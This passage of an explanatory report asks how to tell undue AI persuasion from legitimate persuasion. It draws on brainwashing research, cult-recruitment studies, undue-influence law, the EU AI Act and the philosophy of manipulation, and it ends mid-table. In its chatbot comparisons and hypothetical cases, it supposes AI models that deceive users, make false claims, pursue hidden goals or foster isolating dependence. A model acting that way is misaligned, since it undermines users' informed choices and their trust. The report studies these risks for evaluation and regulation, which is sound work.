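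*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment Skills* (2025) gives some reason to worry about slow change. Over four weeks, people judged whether information was true, with and without help from an AI system. The conversations consistently corrected their mistakes, and the AI may have become more persuasive over time. But when participants judged new items alone after using the AI, their accuracy fell by 7.7 percentage points from each session to the next, compared with 3.5 points for items they judged before using it. The steeper drop may reflect dependence on the AI, though people may also have been tired by the end of a session. If it was dependence, they were adopting more accurate beliefs while becoming worse at judging for themselves, and a follow-up that measured only their beliefs would have shown only the improvement.

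## What did research on conversion and coercive groups find?

Experiments on AI persuasion have followed people for less than a year, mostly after a single conversation. Psychiatrists and sociologists have studied far heavier pressure, from years in Chinese prisons to full-time membership of controversial religious movements. In both settings, a sudden change of belief was a poor sign of brainwashing, though onlookers often took it as one. Harsh coercion produced few lasting converts, and many people who converted suddenly did so freely and were glad of it. How a group treated its recruits was more informative than how suddenly their beliefs changed.

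### Thought reform in Chinese prisons

The American journalist Edward Hunter introduced the word "brainwashing" into English in the early 1950s, translating a Chinese colloquialism. The word seemed to fit some of the Westerners whom China began releasing from prison in 1953. They told reporters in Hong Kong that they were spies, they had deserved their punishment and their jailers had been lenient. There was no evidence that they had spied, and the jailers had been brutal.

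In his 1960 paper *Brainwashing*, the psychologist Edgar Schein describes the method at its most thorough. Officials treated prisoners as guilty from the moment of arrest but usually didn't tell them the charges. Prisoners had to discover their own crimes and confess to them. Hunger, lack of sleep and ankle chains wore them down, and they received no letters. Each newcomer shared a cell with Chinese prisoners who were further along in their own reform and berated the newcomer day and night. A prisoner in manacles needed these cellmates' help to eat.

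Schein calls this stage "unfreezing". In the next stage, prisoners began to see that their cellmates sincerely believed in reform. They grew attached to one or more of them and started to judge their own past by the cellmates' standards. The prisoners did not have to invent anything, because by those standards even a harmless letter home about a trip through farmland counted as economic intelligence for the American enemy.

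Schein estimates that perhaps 50 Westerners went through the full process, and few of them still professed Communist views after their release. In *Thought Reform and the Psychology of Totalism*, the psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton (1961) reached a similar conclusion from interviews with 25 Westerners released from Chinese prisons. He considered only one of them a truly successful convert. Three or four years after their release, most were more hostile to Communism than before their arrest.

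The exception was a Jesuit whom Lifton calls Father Simon. He was still praising thought reform three and a half years after his release, although his fellow priests all disagreed with him. But he still put Catholicism first, and told Lifton he would never sign the Communists a "blank check". Lifton thought Simon had been prone to wholehearted conversions all his life, so it is hard to say how much the prison contributed to his change of views.

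Schein, Schneier and Barker (1961), in *Coercive Persuasion*, interviewed 15 American civilians three to five years after their release. They looked for people who had experienced the full force of the method, so their sample cannot provide a conversion rate, but it does show which kinds of change lasted. Some prisoners came out repeating Communist phrases, then dropped the new views within weeks or months. A very small group kept some of what they had learned, such as worrying about being snobbish or feeling guilty about wanting to buy a house. None had transferred their basic loyalty to the Communists.

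United Nations soldiers captured in the Korean War went through a milder version. Schein found virtually no ideological conversion among them, but plenty of cooperation, such as signing peace petitions or making radio broadcasts. Estimates of how many Americans collaborated ranged from 10% to 70%, depending on what counted as collaboration. More than 40% of the prisoners had died within six months of capture, and the camps gave better food to those who cooperated, so a signature on a petition was weak evidence of what a man believed.

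The former prisoners' accounts did not reliably show how much pressure they had been under. One bishop told Lifton that he had always outwitted his captors, but he had apparently forgotten the concessions he made. Father Simon remembered his treatment as milder than it had been because, like the bishop, he needed a version of events that he could accept.

### From prisons to new religions

By the late 1970s, worried parents were applying the idea of brainwashing to new religious movements. The best known was the Unification Church, led by the Korean preacher Sun Myung Moon. Outsiders called its followers Moonies. Some young people left college to work for the church full time within weeks of attending a weekend workshop. Their families thought this looked like what had happened in the Chinese prisons.

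Lifton had ended his book with a general account of "totalism", whose features included control over all communication and a demand for constant confession. He later learned that "deprogrammers", whom families hired to get relatives out of cults, were using that chapter. He also heard that cult leaders were studying it, supposedly to show that their groups were different.

Margaret Singer, a clinical psychologist who had studied returning prisoners of war with Schein, became the leading advocate of the comparison. She chaired a task force for the American Psychological Association, and the draft by Singer, Goldstein and colleagues (1986), *Report of the Task Force on Deceptive and Indirect Techniques of Persuasion*, sets out the case. Families had described "sudden and frightening personality changes" in relatives who joined cults. The report attributes such changes to a set of techniques:

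- isolation from friends and family
- exhaustion
- group pressure
- control of information
- total dependence on the group
- fear of leaving it

Singer's argument does not depend on physical confinement. People can feel they are choosing freely even when someone has hidden the facts they need to choose well. A student who accepts a dinner invitation without knowing that a church organized it cannot weigh the reasons for staying away. By the time she finds out, she may have new friends who all believe the same thing, and nobody nearby who would argue with them.

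The report's evidence was weaker than its argument. It defined a "totalist" cult partly by the use of manipulative techniques and the danger of harm, so it could not present manipulation by such cults as a finding. It also relied heavily on press reports and on families who had sought help, and it acknowledged that there was no reliable data for comparing harm in cults with harm in the rest of society.

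### How many recruits joined and stayed?

The sociologist Eileen Barker, who is not the Barker of Schein's team, set out to study the Unification Church without relying on its critics or former members. Barker (2011) recalls that she obtained a complete list of British members, chose people from it at random, and interviewed them for eight hours or more. She also lived in the church's centres and gave questionnaires to outsiders for comparison. According to British Religion in Numbers, a catalogue of survey data, her questionnaires reached 224 members, 217 people at workshops and 1,621 who had applied to attend one.

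Barker's book *The Making of a Moonie* (1984) reported on about 1,000 people who went to an overnight workshop in 1979. About 90% had no further involvement. Only 8% joined for more than a week, and fewer than 4% were still members two years later. A review of the book in The Spectator (1984) rounds the last two figures to 10% and 4%. On either version, at least half of those who joined had left within two years, although the church had showered them with compliments at the workshop and never left them alone.

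American workshops had similar results. *Psychological induction into the large-group*, a study of the church's 21-day programme, found that 71% of guests dropped out after the first two days and 9% eventually joined.

Barker concluded that brainwashing could not explain why many guests never joined or why some members left without help. If the workshops had overpowered people's will, they should have worked on more than a small minority. This is a strong objection to the popular idea of an irresistible technique, which Schein and Lifton had also rejected. It is less effective against Singer's argument, because a method can be unfair even if most people resist it, just as a con is dishonest even if it fools only one person in 25.

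Critics also thought that 4% was a lot. By one estimate, only about 1% of the audience at the evangelist Billy Graham's rallies came forward to commit themselves to Christ. Those people then went home to their families and jobs, while the Moonies who stayed became full-time missionaries.

The two sides may also have been describing different branches of the church. Some British members thought their American counterparts were fanatics. Much of the American alarm came from Boonville, a camp in California whose recruiters were unusually systematic and successful, and parents of Moonies made up a large part of the early campaign against cults. Clinicians who generalised from Boonville to thousands of other groups were probably wrong about most of them, but Barker's British figures don't show that Boonville was harmless.

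One of Lifton's 25 Westerners was a lasting convert, which is also 4%. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because Lifton's subjects were not a random sample, the workshop guests had come voluntarily, and joining a church is different from coming to admire Chinese Communism. Still, if lasting conversion were a good measure of coercion, months of chains and interrogation should have produced far more of it than a weekend of talks and flattery. If the two rates really were equal, knowing that someone had lastingly converted would not make it any more likely that they had been through the prison rather than the workshop.

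The workshops clearly influenced those who joined, since hardly any of them would have become Moonies that year without attending, but that alone does not make the influence undue.

### Friends first, beliefs later

The sociologists John Lofland and Rodney Stark offered a different explanation of conversion in 1965. They had watched a small religious group, later identified as an early American branch of the Unification Church, recruit in California. People who joined were usually dissatisfied and already searching for a religious answer. They met the group at a turning point, such as losing a job or moving to a new city. They became friends with members, often while still finding the doctrine absurd, and accepted it only later. People who had close friends or relatives outside the group to talk them out of it seldom became fully committed.

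The later workshop study partly supports this account. Among guests who stayed beyond the first two days, those who joined had weaker personal ties outside the church than those who dropped out. The sequence also explains why a conversion could look abrupt to parents who heard nothing about the weeks their daughter spent making friends before she announced her new faith.

In the Chinese prisons too, prisoners typically grew attached to a cellmate before they accepted the cellmate's view of their crimes. People also freely take up political causes, churches and hobbies because their friends have, so the order of events doesn't distinguish coerced converts from free ones. The difference was that the prison allowed prisoners to form close relationships only as part of their reform, whereas most workshop guests could go home and ask a friend's opinion.

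Other researchers argued that the debate had paid too much attention to how people join. In 1998 the sociologist Benjamin Zablocki proposed studying brainwashing by looking at how hard it is to leave a group. A person might join freely and then find that leaving would mean losing their home, friends and hope of salvation. On this view, groups use coercive techniques mainly to keep members.

Even visitors sometimes found it hard to leave. One guest at a week-long workshop in Barrytown, New York, asked to go home and was told that someone would call a taxi, but nobody did. The guest then called one, but by the time it arrived, the guest's backpack had disappeared. It reappeared after the guest threatened to sue. The guest's beliefs had not changed, so a count of conversions would not have shown this pressure.

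Barker's figures show that at least half of those who joined the British church left within two years, so leaving cannot have been prohibitively difficult for them. The figures are weaker evidence about those who stayed, who might have been content or might have had nowhere else to go. Barker (1986), in *Religious Movements*, reviews the competing explanations for joining, from brainwashing to pressures and attractions in the wider society.

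### Psychologists, courts and psychiatrists

The American Psychological Association never endorsed Singer's report. In December 1986, Dorothy Thomas (1986) told the task force in *APA Memorandum on Brainwashing 1986* that most members of the board responsible for it thought the draft was good. But the board rejected the draft after two outside experts and two of its own members reviewed it. Its *Memorandum* (1987) of 11 May stated that the report lacked "scientific rigor" and an "evenhanded critical approach".

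One outside reviewer, Benjamin Beit-Hallahmi, called brainwashing a sensationalist explanation that psychologists should not use, though he was inclined to agree that many cult leaders were dishonest. The other, Jeffrey Fisher, found no good data behind the report's conclusions. He added that patients can become dependent on their therapists or doctors in much the same way, and that investigators would need to judge each group separately.

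Scholars have often cited the memorandum as a scientific rejection of brainwashing. *Mind Control in New Religious Movements* criticises experts who treated it as the association's last word. The board had also written that it lacked the information to take a position, so it rejected a report without ruling on the theory. The association's withdrawal from a court brief is just as easy to misread. It had signed the brief, which opposed the theory, earlier in 1987 and then withdrew its signature. It later explained that its reasons were procedural and that it had never rejected the brief's substance.

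That brief concerned a lawsuit by two former Moonies, David Molko and Tracy Leal, who said recruiters had denied belonging to the church and then converted them through subtle mind control. In *Molko v. Holy Spirit Assn* (1988), the Supreme Court of California allowed their fraud claims to go to trial. The Los Angeles Times' *Church Can Be Sued on Recruiting* reports that the justices voted six to one, reasoning that the constitution fully protects religious belief but not everything people do on its behalf.

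The court left a jury to decide whether Molko had lost the ability to make independent decisions after recruiters allegedly deceived him into submitting to coercive persuasion. It did not itself find that anyone had been brainwashed. It rejected Leal's claim that threats of divine punishment amounted to false imprisonment, because such threats were protected religious speech.

In the federal case *United States v. Fishman* (1990), a defendant charged with mail fraud pleaded insanity and said that the Church of Scientology had brainwashed him. Judge Jensen let one expert testify about Fishman's state of mind but excluded testimony that religious cults coercively persuade their members, because he found that scientists did not generally accept that theory. Other judges followed him, which made the theory much harder to use in court.

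The two rulings are compatible because one concerned whether the constitution barred a fraud claim and the other whether a theory was established enough for expert testimony. Neither treated a sudden conversion as proof of coercion. The older law of undue influence over wills and contracts has its own tests and doesn't depend on a theory of brainwashing.

DSM-5, the American Psychiatric Association's 2013 diagnostic manual, still includes "identity disturbance due to prolonged and intense coercive persuasion" as an example of a dissociative disorder. The entry covers people who have lasting changes in their identity, or consciously question it, after experiences such as torture, long political imprisonment, or recruitment by a cult or terrorist organisation. It supports Singer's view that such pressure can do serious psychological damage, but doesn't show how often this happens. The diagnosis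 also requires far more than a new opinion, so the nurse would not qualify merely because she had changed her mind about assisted dying, even if a chatbot had lied to her.

### Sudden changes that people welcome

Psychologists studied beneficial sudden conversions long before anyone spoke of brainwashing. In *The Varieties of Religious Experience* (1902), William James describes S. H. Hadley, a homeless alcoholic who converted one evening at a New York mission. Hadley reported that he never wanted a drink again, and he spent much of his later life helping other alcoholics. James argued that people should judge a conversion by how the convert lives afterwards, however sudden it was.

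James also suspected that many sudden changes had been developing for a long time outside the person's awareness. If so, a reversal that seems to take fifteen minutes might have begun much earlier. The nurse might have started to doubt her position years ago, at the bedside of a patient she could not help, and the chatbot might only have made her aware of the doubt. This is hard to test, because people who have changed their minds can easily find early signs of the change in their memories.

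A century later, the psychologists William Miller and Janet C'de Baca interviewed people who had undergone "quantum change", their term for a sudden and profound transformation. Some described a mystical experience, and others a sudden insight. Many said their values had reversed, with wealth or achievement mattering much less and honesty or inner peace much more. Most regarded the change as one of the best things that had happened to them, and it had generally lasted when the researchers contacted many of them again about ten years later.

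The interviews show that a change can be fast, deep and lasting without anyone manipulating the person. They can't be used to estimate what share of sudden changes are benign. These people volunteered because they had a striking story to tell, and those whose sudden change ended badly may have been less eager to do so.

Families of cult members often said that the convert had become a different person. In a 1999 review of research on religious conversion and personality, the psychologist Raymond Paloutzian and two colleagues found that basic traits, such as how outgoing someone is, hardly changed, but that goals, values, behaviour and sense of purpose could change a great deal. So a family might be right that their daughter had become a different person in the ways that mattered to them, but she could have changed just as much if she had converted freely.

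### Signs that told more than the reversal

Free and coerced converts could look alike, so researchers and courts learned more from how others had treated them. Isolation, dependence, deception and difficulty of leaving came up repeatedly. The table compares how these four features appeared in the Chinese prisons and the Unification Church with how they might appear when someone uses a chatbot.

| Feature | Chinese prisons | Unification Church | Chatbot |
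|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation | No letters, and no friendships except as part of reform | Recruiters stayed with workshop guests throughout | Cannot cut anyone off, but can fill the evenings of someone who is already alone |
| Dependence | Manacled prisoners needed cellmates' help to eat | Full-time members relied on the church for home, work and friends | Can become a person's main confidant or adviser |
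| Deception | Some interrogators promised release for a confession, then broke the promise | Some recruiters allegedly hid which group they belonged to | Can make false claims or pursue a goal the user doesn't know about |
| Cost of leaving | Longer imprisonment and threats of death | Loss of home and friends, and fear of divine punishment | Usually low, though some users would lose a companion |

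None of these four features proves coercion on its own. Monasteries also isolate their members, for example, and patients also depend on their doctors. Deception is probably the most telling, because it is harder to justify and an investigator can often check it. No one has measured how accurately the features distinguish coerced converts from free ones, and the case for them rests on interviews, observation and legal reasoning. But an investigator can look for them without knowing whether the person changed sides, so they provide evidence that a reversal does not provide.

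A chatbot also lacks much of what made these groups powerful. Schein thought the prison cell worked largely because several people held the same view, apparently independently, and at least one of them could usually see through a prisoner's excuses. Recruits to the Unification Church moved in with people who shared their new beliefs. The nurse hears from a single chatbot and can then ring her daughter, who still opposes assisted dying. The lack of a surrounding group may be one reason most of AI's effect on policy opinions fades within months.

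The personal bonds in Lofland and Stark's account also cannot explain the experiments, in which AI systems reversed people's positions in about 15 minutes with no friendship beforehand. Such bonds might matter much more for someone who has confided in the same chatbot every night for a year. The workshop findings suggest paying particular attention to users with few close ties to other people.

Chatbots are easier to investigate in one way, because their side of every conversation is in writing. Lifton had to reconstruct years of pressure from the memories of people who badly needed to make sense of it, and Barker had to live with the Moonies to see how they recruited. The nurse's transcripts would show whether the chatbot had discouraged her from talking to her family or made her feel guilty when she tried to end a conversation.

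## How does the law treat a sudden change in settled intentions?

When someone abandons a long-standing plan in favour of a person they depend on, courts treat the change as a reason to investigate, but not proof of undue influence. Judges also ask how much the person trusted the other party, what that party did, and whether the change has an innocent explanation. Much of this reasoning could also apply to conversations with AI. Proving a breach of the EU's rules on AI manipulation likewise requires much more than a change of mind.

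Suppose Edith is an 86-year-old widow whose 1995 and 2010 wills both divided her estate equally between her son and daughter. Last spring she broke her hip and hired a carer, Martin. Six months later she signed a new will that left him everything. Her children are sure that he manipulated her, but she might have been grateful to the only person who visited every day.

### Gifts made during a person's lifetime

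If Edith had instead given Martin her house while she was alive, an English court would apply the principles the House of Lords set out in *Royal Bank of Scotland v. Etridge* (2001). The case combined eight appeals about wives who had put up their share of the family home as security for their husbands' business or personal debts. Lord Nicholls, whose opinion the other judges supported, wrote that courts must ask how a person's intention was produced. Influence is undue if the consent it secured "ought not fairly to be treated as the expression of a person's free will".

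Whoever alleges undue influence has to prove it, but two facts are normally enough to support an inference:

1. Edith trusted Martin to manage her financial affairs.
2. The gift calls for an explanation, because the ordinary motives of people in their position don't readily account for it.

Martin would then probably lose unless he produced evidence of an innocent explanation. Lawyers call this a shift in the evidential burden. The court still decides, on all the evidence, whether the person who alleged undue influence has proved it.

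The second requirement keeps ordinary gifts out of court. Lord Nicholls thought it would be absurd to presume undue influence whenever a child gives a parent a Christmas present. The more a gift disadvantages a vulnerable person, the more convincing the explanation has to be, so Martin would need a much better explanation for a house than for a watch.

In some relationships, such as doctor and patient or solicitor and client, courts presume that one person had influence over the other, but not that they abused it. Carers are not among Lord Nicholls' examples, so Edith's family would have to show that she trusted or depended on Martin.

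Martin's best evidence might be that Edith had seen an independent solicitor. But Lord Nicholls warned that someone can fully understand a gift and still make it under undue influence. Similarly, the nurse might be able to explain every argument for assisted dying and still have adopted her new view out of dependence on the chatbot.

### Wills and the need for coercion

Edith's children would find it harder to challenge the will. The Society of Will Writers' *In CASE you missed it…* explains that English courts do not presume undue influence over wills, as they can with lifetime gifts. The children would have to prove that coercion or fraud had overridden their mother's wishes, and persuasion would not be enough.

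The Court of Appeal's *Rita Rea v Remo Rea & Ors* (2024) concerned two wills made by Anna Rea. The first, from 1986, divided her estate equally between her daughter and three sons. The second, from 2015, left her house to the daughter, Rita. According to Today's Wills and Probate's *Will struck out for undue influence is restored on appeal at EWCA*, the High Court sided with the sons, but the Court of Appeal restored the 2015 will, finding no direct evidence of coercion. Professionals who had dealt with Anna testified that she consistently wanted Rita to have the house, and Rita had cared for her for six years. Bishop & Sewell's *Rea v Rea* (2024) notes that two trial judges had reached different conclusions on the same issue, and that the Court of Appeal called undue influence "inherently improbable".

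A different judge set aside the will of Mrs Jones. The Gazette's *Wills and undue influence* reports that she signed it with no legal or medical professionals involved, and that her child, Ceri Jones, then distanced her further from family, friends and social workers. The judge concluded that Ceri had overcome Mrs Jones's volition "without convincing her judgment".

That phrase matters for AI because a chatbot that changes someone's mind usually does convince their judgment. If the nurse sincerely comes to support assisted dying, her change would count as persuasion under the test for wills, even if she adopted the view because she trusted the chatbot too much. The test is therefore much narrower than the definition of undue influence given at the start. English law has a separate ground for setting aside a will when someone knowingly told lies that turned the person making it against a relative.

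The coercion test may also miss real abuse. The Law Commission's *Recommendations to modernise wills law to promote testamentary freedom*, published in May 2025, argues that undue influence over wills is too hard to prove because it often happens in private. The commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, recommended letting courts infer undue influence from evidence that gives reasonable grounds to suspect it, but left the decision to the government. Under such a rule, Edith's abrupt change could count for more, but her children would still need other evidence that Martin was behind it.

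### Suspicious circumstances in American law

American courts are more willing to presume undue influence over a will. Many draw on the *Restatement (Third) of Property*, a summary of the law by the American Law Institute. Under section 8.3, a presumption arises if the person who made the will had a confidential relationship with the alleged wrongdoer and there were suspicious circumstances. As in *Etridge*, the other side must then produce evidence, but whoever alleges undue influence must still persuade the court. A hired carer can have a confidential relationship with someone ill or feeble.

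The Restatement gives eight examples of what courts may consider, and *Influence* (MacKenzie, Blum and Swanda) quotes them in full. The table shows how each might appear in Edith's case.

| What courts consider | Edith's case |
|---|---|
| Physical or mental weakness | She is recovering from surgery and tires easily |
| The other party's role in preparing the will | Martin chose the lawyer and made the appointment |
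| Independent advice | Martin stayed in the room throughout |
| Secrecy or haste | She signed within a week and told nobody |
| Changed attitudes toward others | She now says her children only want her money |
| A marked difference from earlier wills | Neither earlier will mentioned a carer |
| A settled intention in earlier wills | Both divided her estate equally between her children |
| An unnatural or unfair result | She disinherited a daughter who had always helped her |

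Edith made two earlier wills on the same terms, 15 years apart, which shows that she had a settled intention. These wills serve much the same purpose as the two baseline readings in the stricter measure of reversal.

A reversal of a settled intention can have a good explanation. In the Idaho Supreme Court's *Gestner v. Divine* (2022), two stepchildren challenged a change to a family trust. The trust had included a special bequest to them since 1999, but in 2018 their stepmother, Marjorie Woodfin, removed it and left everything to her daughter Julie, who cared for her. Marjorie died less than five months later, aged 92. She had also signed a note saying that most of her money had been spent on her care, although the trust still held more than $450,000.

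The court called an unnatural result a "red flag of warning" but upheld the change. Marjorie's lawyer had met her alone, raised the possibility that Julie was influencing her, and recorded that she insisted she made her own decisions. Witnesses said she went skydiving and did not take orders. The trial judge found that she had agonised over the decision for nearly a year. The court adopted the Restatement's presumption but held that it did not apply because Marjorie was not subservient to Julie.

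A North Carolina case described by MacKenzie and colleagues looked more troubling. Between 1992 and March 2005, a businessman made five wills that put his share of a meat-packing company into a trust that would pay his wife an income. In September 2005, weeks before his death, he left her everything outright. She had removed his telephone and had stopped him three times from speaking to his lawyer. He told the lawyer to write the will the way she wanted it. The state's supreme court sent the case to trial, without declaring the will invalid, because jurors could reasonably disagree about what had happened.

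Both people reversed a long-standing plan in favour of someone who cared for them. The wife's control over her husband's contact with his lawyer was better evidence of undue influence than the change itself.

California has written a similar approach into statute. Section 15610.70, as published in FindLaw's *California Code, Welfare and Institutions Code*, defines undue influence as "excessive persuasion" that overcomes a person's free will and "results in inequity". Courts must consider the victim's vulnerability, the influencer's apparent authority, the influencer's tactics, and the fairness of the result. Evidence about the result can include "any divergence from the victim's prior intent". But an unfair result alone does not prove undue influence, so Edith's children could not win just by comparing her old and new wills.

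### Does the law protect free choice or punish unusual choices?

Some critics think courts overturn wills mainly because they disapprove of the result. Spivack (2010), in *Why the Testamentary Doctrine of Undue Influence Should Be Abolished*, argues that the doctrine keeps money in families and enforces social norms while claiming to protect free choice. She illustrates this with a case that looks much like Edith's. Rose Lakatosh, an elderly woman estranged from most of her family, left all but $1,000 of her $268,000 estate to Roger Jacobs, who had begun visiting her daily. Jacobs's second cousin drafted the will, and Jacobs used a power of attorney to transfer more than $128,000 of her money to himself and a girlfriend.

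A court refused to accept Lakatosh's will. Spivack questions whether relatives who had abandoned Lakatosh deserved the money more than someone who had kept her company for a time, though she doesn't defend the transfers. She also points out that the undue influence doctrine did nothing to protect Lakatosh while she was alive.

MacKenzie and colleagues reply that courts are supposed to protect the way a person decides, not impose a particular result. That describes the aim well, but judges can easily rely on their own views about families when deciding what is "unnatural" or "unfair".

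The same problem could affect an evaluation of AI. Investigators who oppose assisted dying might find the nurse's reversal suspicious, then accept an equally abrupt reversal in the other direction as a return to good sense. To avoid this, they should select reversals to investigate based on the strength of the original commitment and the size of the change, regardless of which side the person ends up on. They could also hide the direction of the change from whoever makes that first selection.

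### What carries over to a chatbot?

**Trust** has the clearest counterpart. American courts recognise a "reliant" relationship, in which someone is used to being guided by another's judgment or advice. A user who has asked the same chatbot about money, health and family every night for a year might fit that description. A participant who argues with an unfamiliar chatbot for 15 minutes would not, so most of the reversals in experiments lack one of the two things needed to shift the burden in court.

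**Apparent authority** is also relevant to AI influence. California courts can consider whether someone exerting influence is an expert or claims to be one. A chatbot can sound like a doctor or a lawyer, and its users may not know when a subject is beyond its competence. Its authority could be justified if its advice is usually good, so investigators would also need to check how reliable it is on the subject in question.

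**Secrecy and haste** apply differently to chatbots. Most people talk to them alone, so privacy is hardly suspicious. A chatbot with hidden instructions to promote one side would be closer to Martin secretly arranging the will. Haste matters in law because someone may sign away a house before they can reconsider. It matters less for the nurse, who can go back to her old opinion the next morning, unless the chatbot has urged her to act on the new one that night.

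**Who benefits** is much harder to judge with a chatbot. Martin would inherit a house, but a chatbot gains nothing when the nurse changes her mind about assisted dying. The company that runs it might gain from other reversals, such as firm supporters of strict AI regulation coming to oppose it. A campaign or advertiser might also have paid for the influence. Investigators would have more reason for suspicion if users' reversals tended to favor the company, but they would still have to rule out good arguments as the cause.

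A change of opinion also gives a court no real equivalent of a transaction to set aside. A judge can return a house to Edith or enforce her earlier will, but cannot sensibly order the nurse to oppose assisted dying again. There is no obvious way to measure how much the nurse's new opinion disadvantages her.

Courts infer undue influence from circumstances because they rarely have direct evidence. In 1931 the Arkansas Supreme Court compared undue influence to a snake crossing a rock, which "leaves no track behind it". Conversations with a chatbot do leave a record, but the company usually holds the transcripts, along with its own instructions to the model, and an outside investigator may have neither. American courts sometimes use presumptions to correct this kind of imbalance in access to evidence. A regulator could do something similar by requiring the company to produce its records when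 many reversals of firm commitments coincide with heavy reliance on its chatbot, and then giving the records more weight than the reversals.

### Article 5 of the EU AI Act

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, bans certain uses of AI outright. Since February 2025, these have included manipulation and the exploitation of people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or social or economic situation. The table sets out the main elements of the manipulation ban and what a reversal rate could contribute to proving each.

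| What has to be shown | What a firm reversal rate could contribute |
|---|---|
| The system used subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques | Almost nothing, since honest arguments can also reverse people's positions |
| These techniques materially distorted behaviour by appreciably impairing people's ability to make an informed decision | Some evidence of a strong effect, but not of impaired decision-making |
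| People made decisions they would not otherwise have made | Good evidence, if a control group reversed less often and the study measured decisions as well as opinions |
| The result was significant harm, or was reasonably likely to be | Nothing without separate evidence about the consequences |

The distortion can be either the system's objective or its effect, so evidence about effects matters even if the company did not want to distort anyone's behaviour. But a reversal of opinion may not change behaviour. If a chatbot gave the nurse invented figures and she changed her mind, a regulator could point to deception but might struggle to identify significant harm. The case would be much clearer if a chatbot deceived Edith into handing over her savings, even though she had never held a firm opinion about the investment.

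Experiments are poorly suited to proving significant harm, because researchers cannot ethically cause it. Akbulut and colleagues deliberately measured effects that fall short of the Act's threshold, such as changes in how people divided an imaginary sum. They treat small effects as a possible sign of larger risks, and argue that minor harm to many people could add up to serious harm to society. Both ideas are plausible, but a regulator would need evidence linking the laboratory results to harm outside the laboratory.

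### The code of practice

Reversal rates are more relevant to the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025 to help developers comply with the AI Act. Harmful manipulation is one of four risks that signatories agree to assess in their most advanced models, alongside cyberattacks, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. The code describes it as the strategic distortion of people's behaviour or beliefs, aimed at large populations or at people who make high-stakes decisions. Because this description includes beliefs, a change of opinion is relevant even if nobody has acted on it yet.

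The code also covers what a model could do across many people. A randomised comparison of how often people reverse firm commitments after using different models would be reasonable evidence about that, if the developer also checked how each model had persuaded people.

Akbulut and colleagues object that the code, like Article 5, defines harmful manipulation mainly by its outcomes. They think evaluations should also count manipulative tactics, because attempts to bypass someone's reasoning are wrong even when they fail, and because developers can observe a model's behaviour before release.

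The code sets no reversal rate at which a model becomes unacceptable. Signatories define their own levels of risk and have to justify them. A developer that chose a limit of, say, five extra reversals per 100 firm opponents would have to explain why five was tolerable and say how many people were likely to have such a conversation once the model was in use.

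## How can a justified change of mind be told from an undue one?

No single test reliably separates a justified change of mind from an undue one. Philosophers have proposed judging a change by how the influence worked, how well supported the new view is, or whether the person would stand by the change after learning how it came about. These standards often conflict. With AI, researchers can also test whether a system persuades people of falsehoods as easily as of truths, and whether a change lasts after someone corrects the system's errors. Researchers have run both tests in experiments on conspiracy theories, and the results give little support to the assumption that stronger influence is more likely to be undue.

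The standards are easier to compare on particular cases. Suppose four people each give up a firm position after talking with a chatbot:

- A conspiracy theorist has believed for twenty years that the US government planned the September 11 attacks. The chatbot answers his evidence point by point with accurate facts, and he drops the theory.
- A voter has opposed new nuclear power stations since she was a student. In fifteen minutes the chatbot makes 30 claims in their favour, five of them false, and she changes sides.
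- A patient has refused a heart operation for eight years because she is afraid of dying on the operating table. The chatbot tells her that 90% of patients survive but never mentions that 10% die, and she agrees to the operation.
- A churchgoer talks about his doubts with the chatbot every evening for six weeks. It gives him honest arguments against his religion but never suggests that he talk to anyone at his church, and he leaves.

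### Did the influence work through reasons?

By one standard, a change of mind is justified if the influence worked through the person's reasons and undue if it bypassed them. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, define manipulation as hidden influence that exploits weaknesses in how someone makes decisions. They think it does some harm even when it leaves people better off, because it damages the process of deciding. In their example, a bad habit that someone has fought all their life suddenly disappears. The person would be happy, but might also be confused and suspicious about the cause.

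The main advantage of this standard is that investigators don't have to know the right answer. They can read the patient's transcript and object to how the chatbot described the risk, without deciding whether she should have the operation.

Telling a justified change of mind from an undue one requires knowing what it means to work around someone's reasons, and philosophers have not agreed on that. Robert Noggle explains in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) that if manipulation has to bypass reasoning completely, as people imagine subliminal advertising does, then nagging and guilt trips don't count. If it only has to involve something other than reasons, then dressing up for a job interview counts too. Defining it as hidden influence also leaves out most guilt trips, since the target usually notices them. Susser and colleagues suspect that these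 are mostly failed attempts to hide the influence.

Noggle's own 2025 proposal is that manipulation works by causing a mistake. The target may form a false belief, feel misplaced guilt, pay too much attention to a minor point, or give in to pressure against their better judgment. This fits the voter well, since she may have reasoned carefully but started from five false claims.

It is less clear whether a chatbot can manipulate someone without intending to. Noggle describes several answers, including one from the philosopher Michael Klenk, who thinks influence can be manipulative just because whoever exerts it is careless about whether it shows people real reasons. That would cover a company that trained a model to be persuasive and never checked how it persuaded people.

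In *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?*, Gorin (2014) argues that someone can manipulate another person by offering only good reasons. In one example, James stands to inherit money from his cousin Jacques, who is convinced that life would be meaningless without God. James presents the most powerful arguments against God's existence. Jacques considers them calmly, loses his faith and ends his life, as James intended. Jacques reasoned well by his own standards, yet James seems to have manipulated him.

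The example might show only that James acted wickedly, not that Jacques had poor grounds for his new belief. James chose his arguments because they would work, and he would presumably have used bad ones if those had worked better. In later work, Gorin describes manipulation as influence that deliberately fails to track reasons. Investigators could not detect such manipulation from a transcript alone if the arguments happened to be sound. They would have to find out what the persuader would have said if the best reasons had supported the opposite conclusion.

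A questionable process also doesn't always explain why someone changed their mind. Akbulut and colleagues found that manipulative cues did not consistently predict whether people changed their minds.

### Is the new view better supported?

Another standard is whether the new view is more accurate than the old one. Few people would say that the chatbot influenced the conspiracy theorist unduly, because he used to believe something false and no longer does. This standard works well when the facts are clear, but it is harder to apply to the voter, because no fact-checker can settle whether the country should build nuclear power stations.

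*DeliberationBench* offers a way around this problem by using deliberative polls as a comparison, since they show where informed discussion leads. In each poll, a random sample of citizens reads balanced briefing materials, discusses proposals in small groups and questions experts who disagree with one another. Organisers survey the participants before and after.

The researchers used four such polls from 2019 to 2023, with 2,460 American participants. They then had 4,088 other Americans give their views on some of the same 65 proposals and talk with one of six AI models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. Three quarters discussed the proposals, and the rest formed a control group that talked about travel. The policy conversations lasted ten minutes on average. Nobody told the models to persuade anyone, so the results describe ordinary discussion.

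| What the researchers measured | Deliberative polls | Conversations with AI |
|---|---|---|
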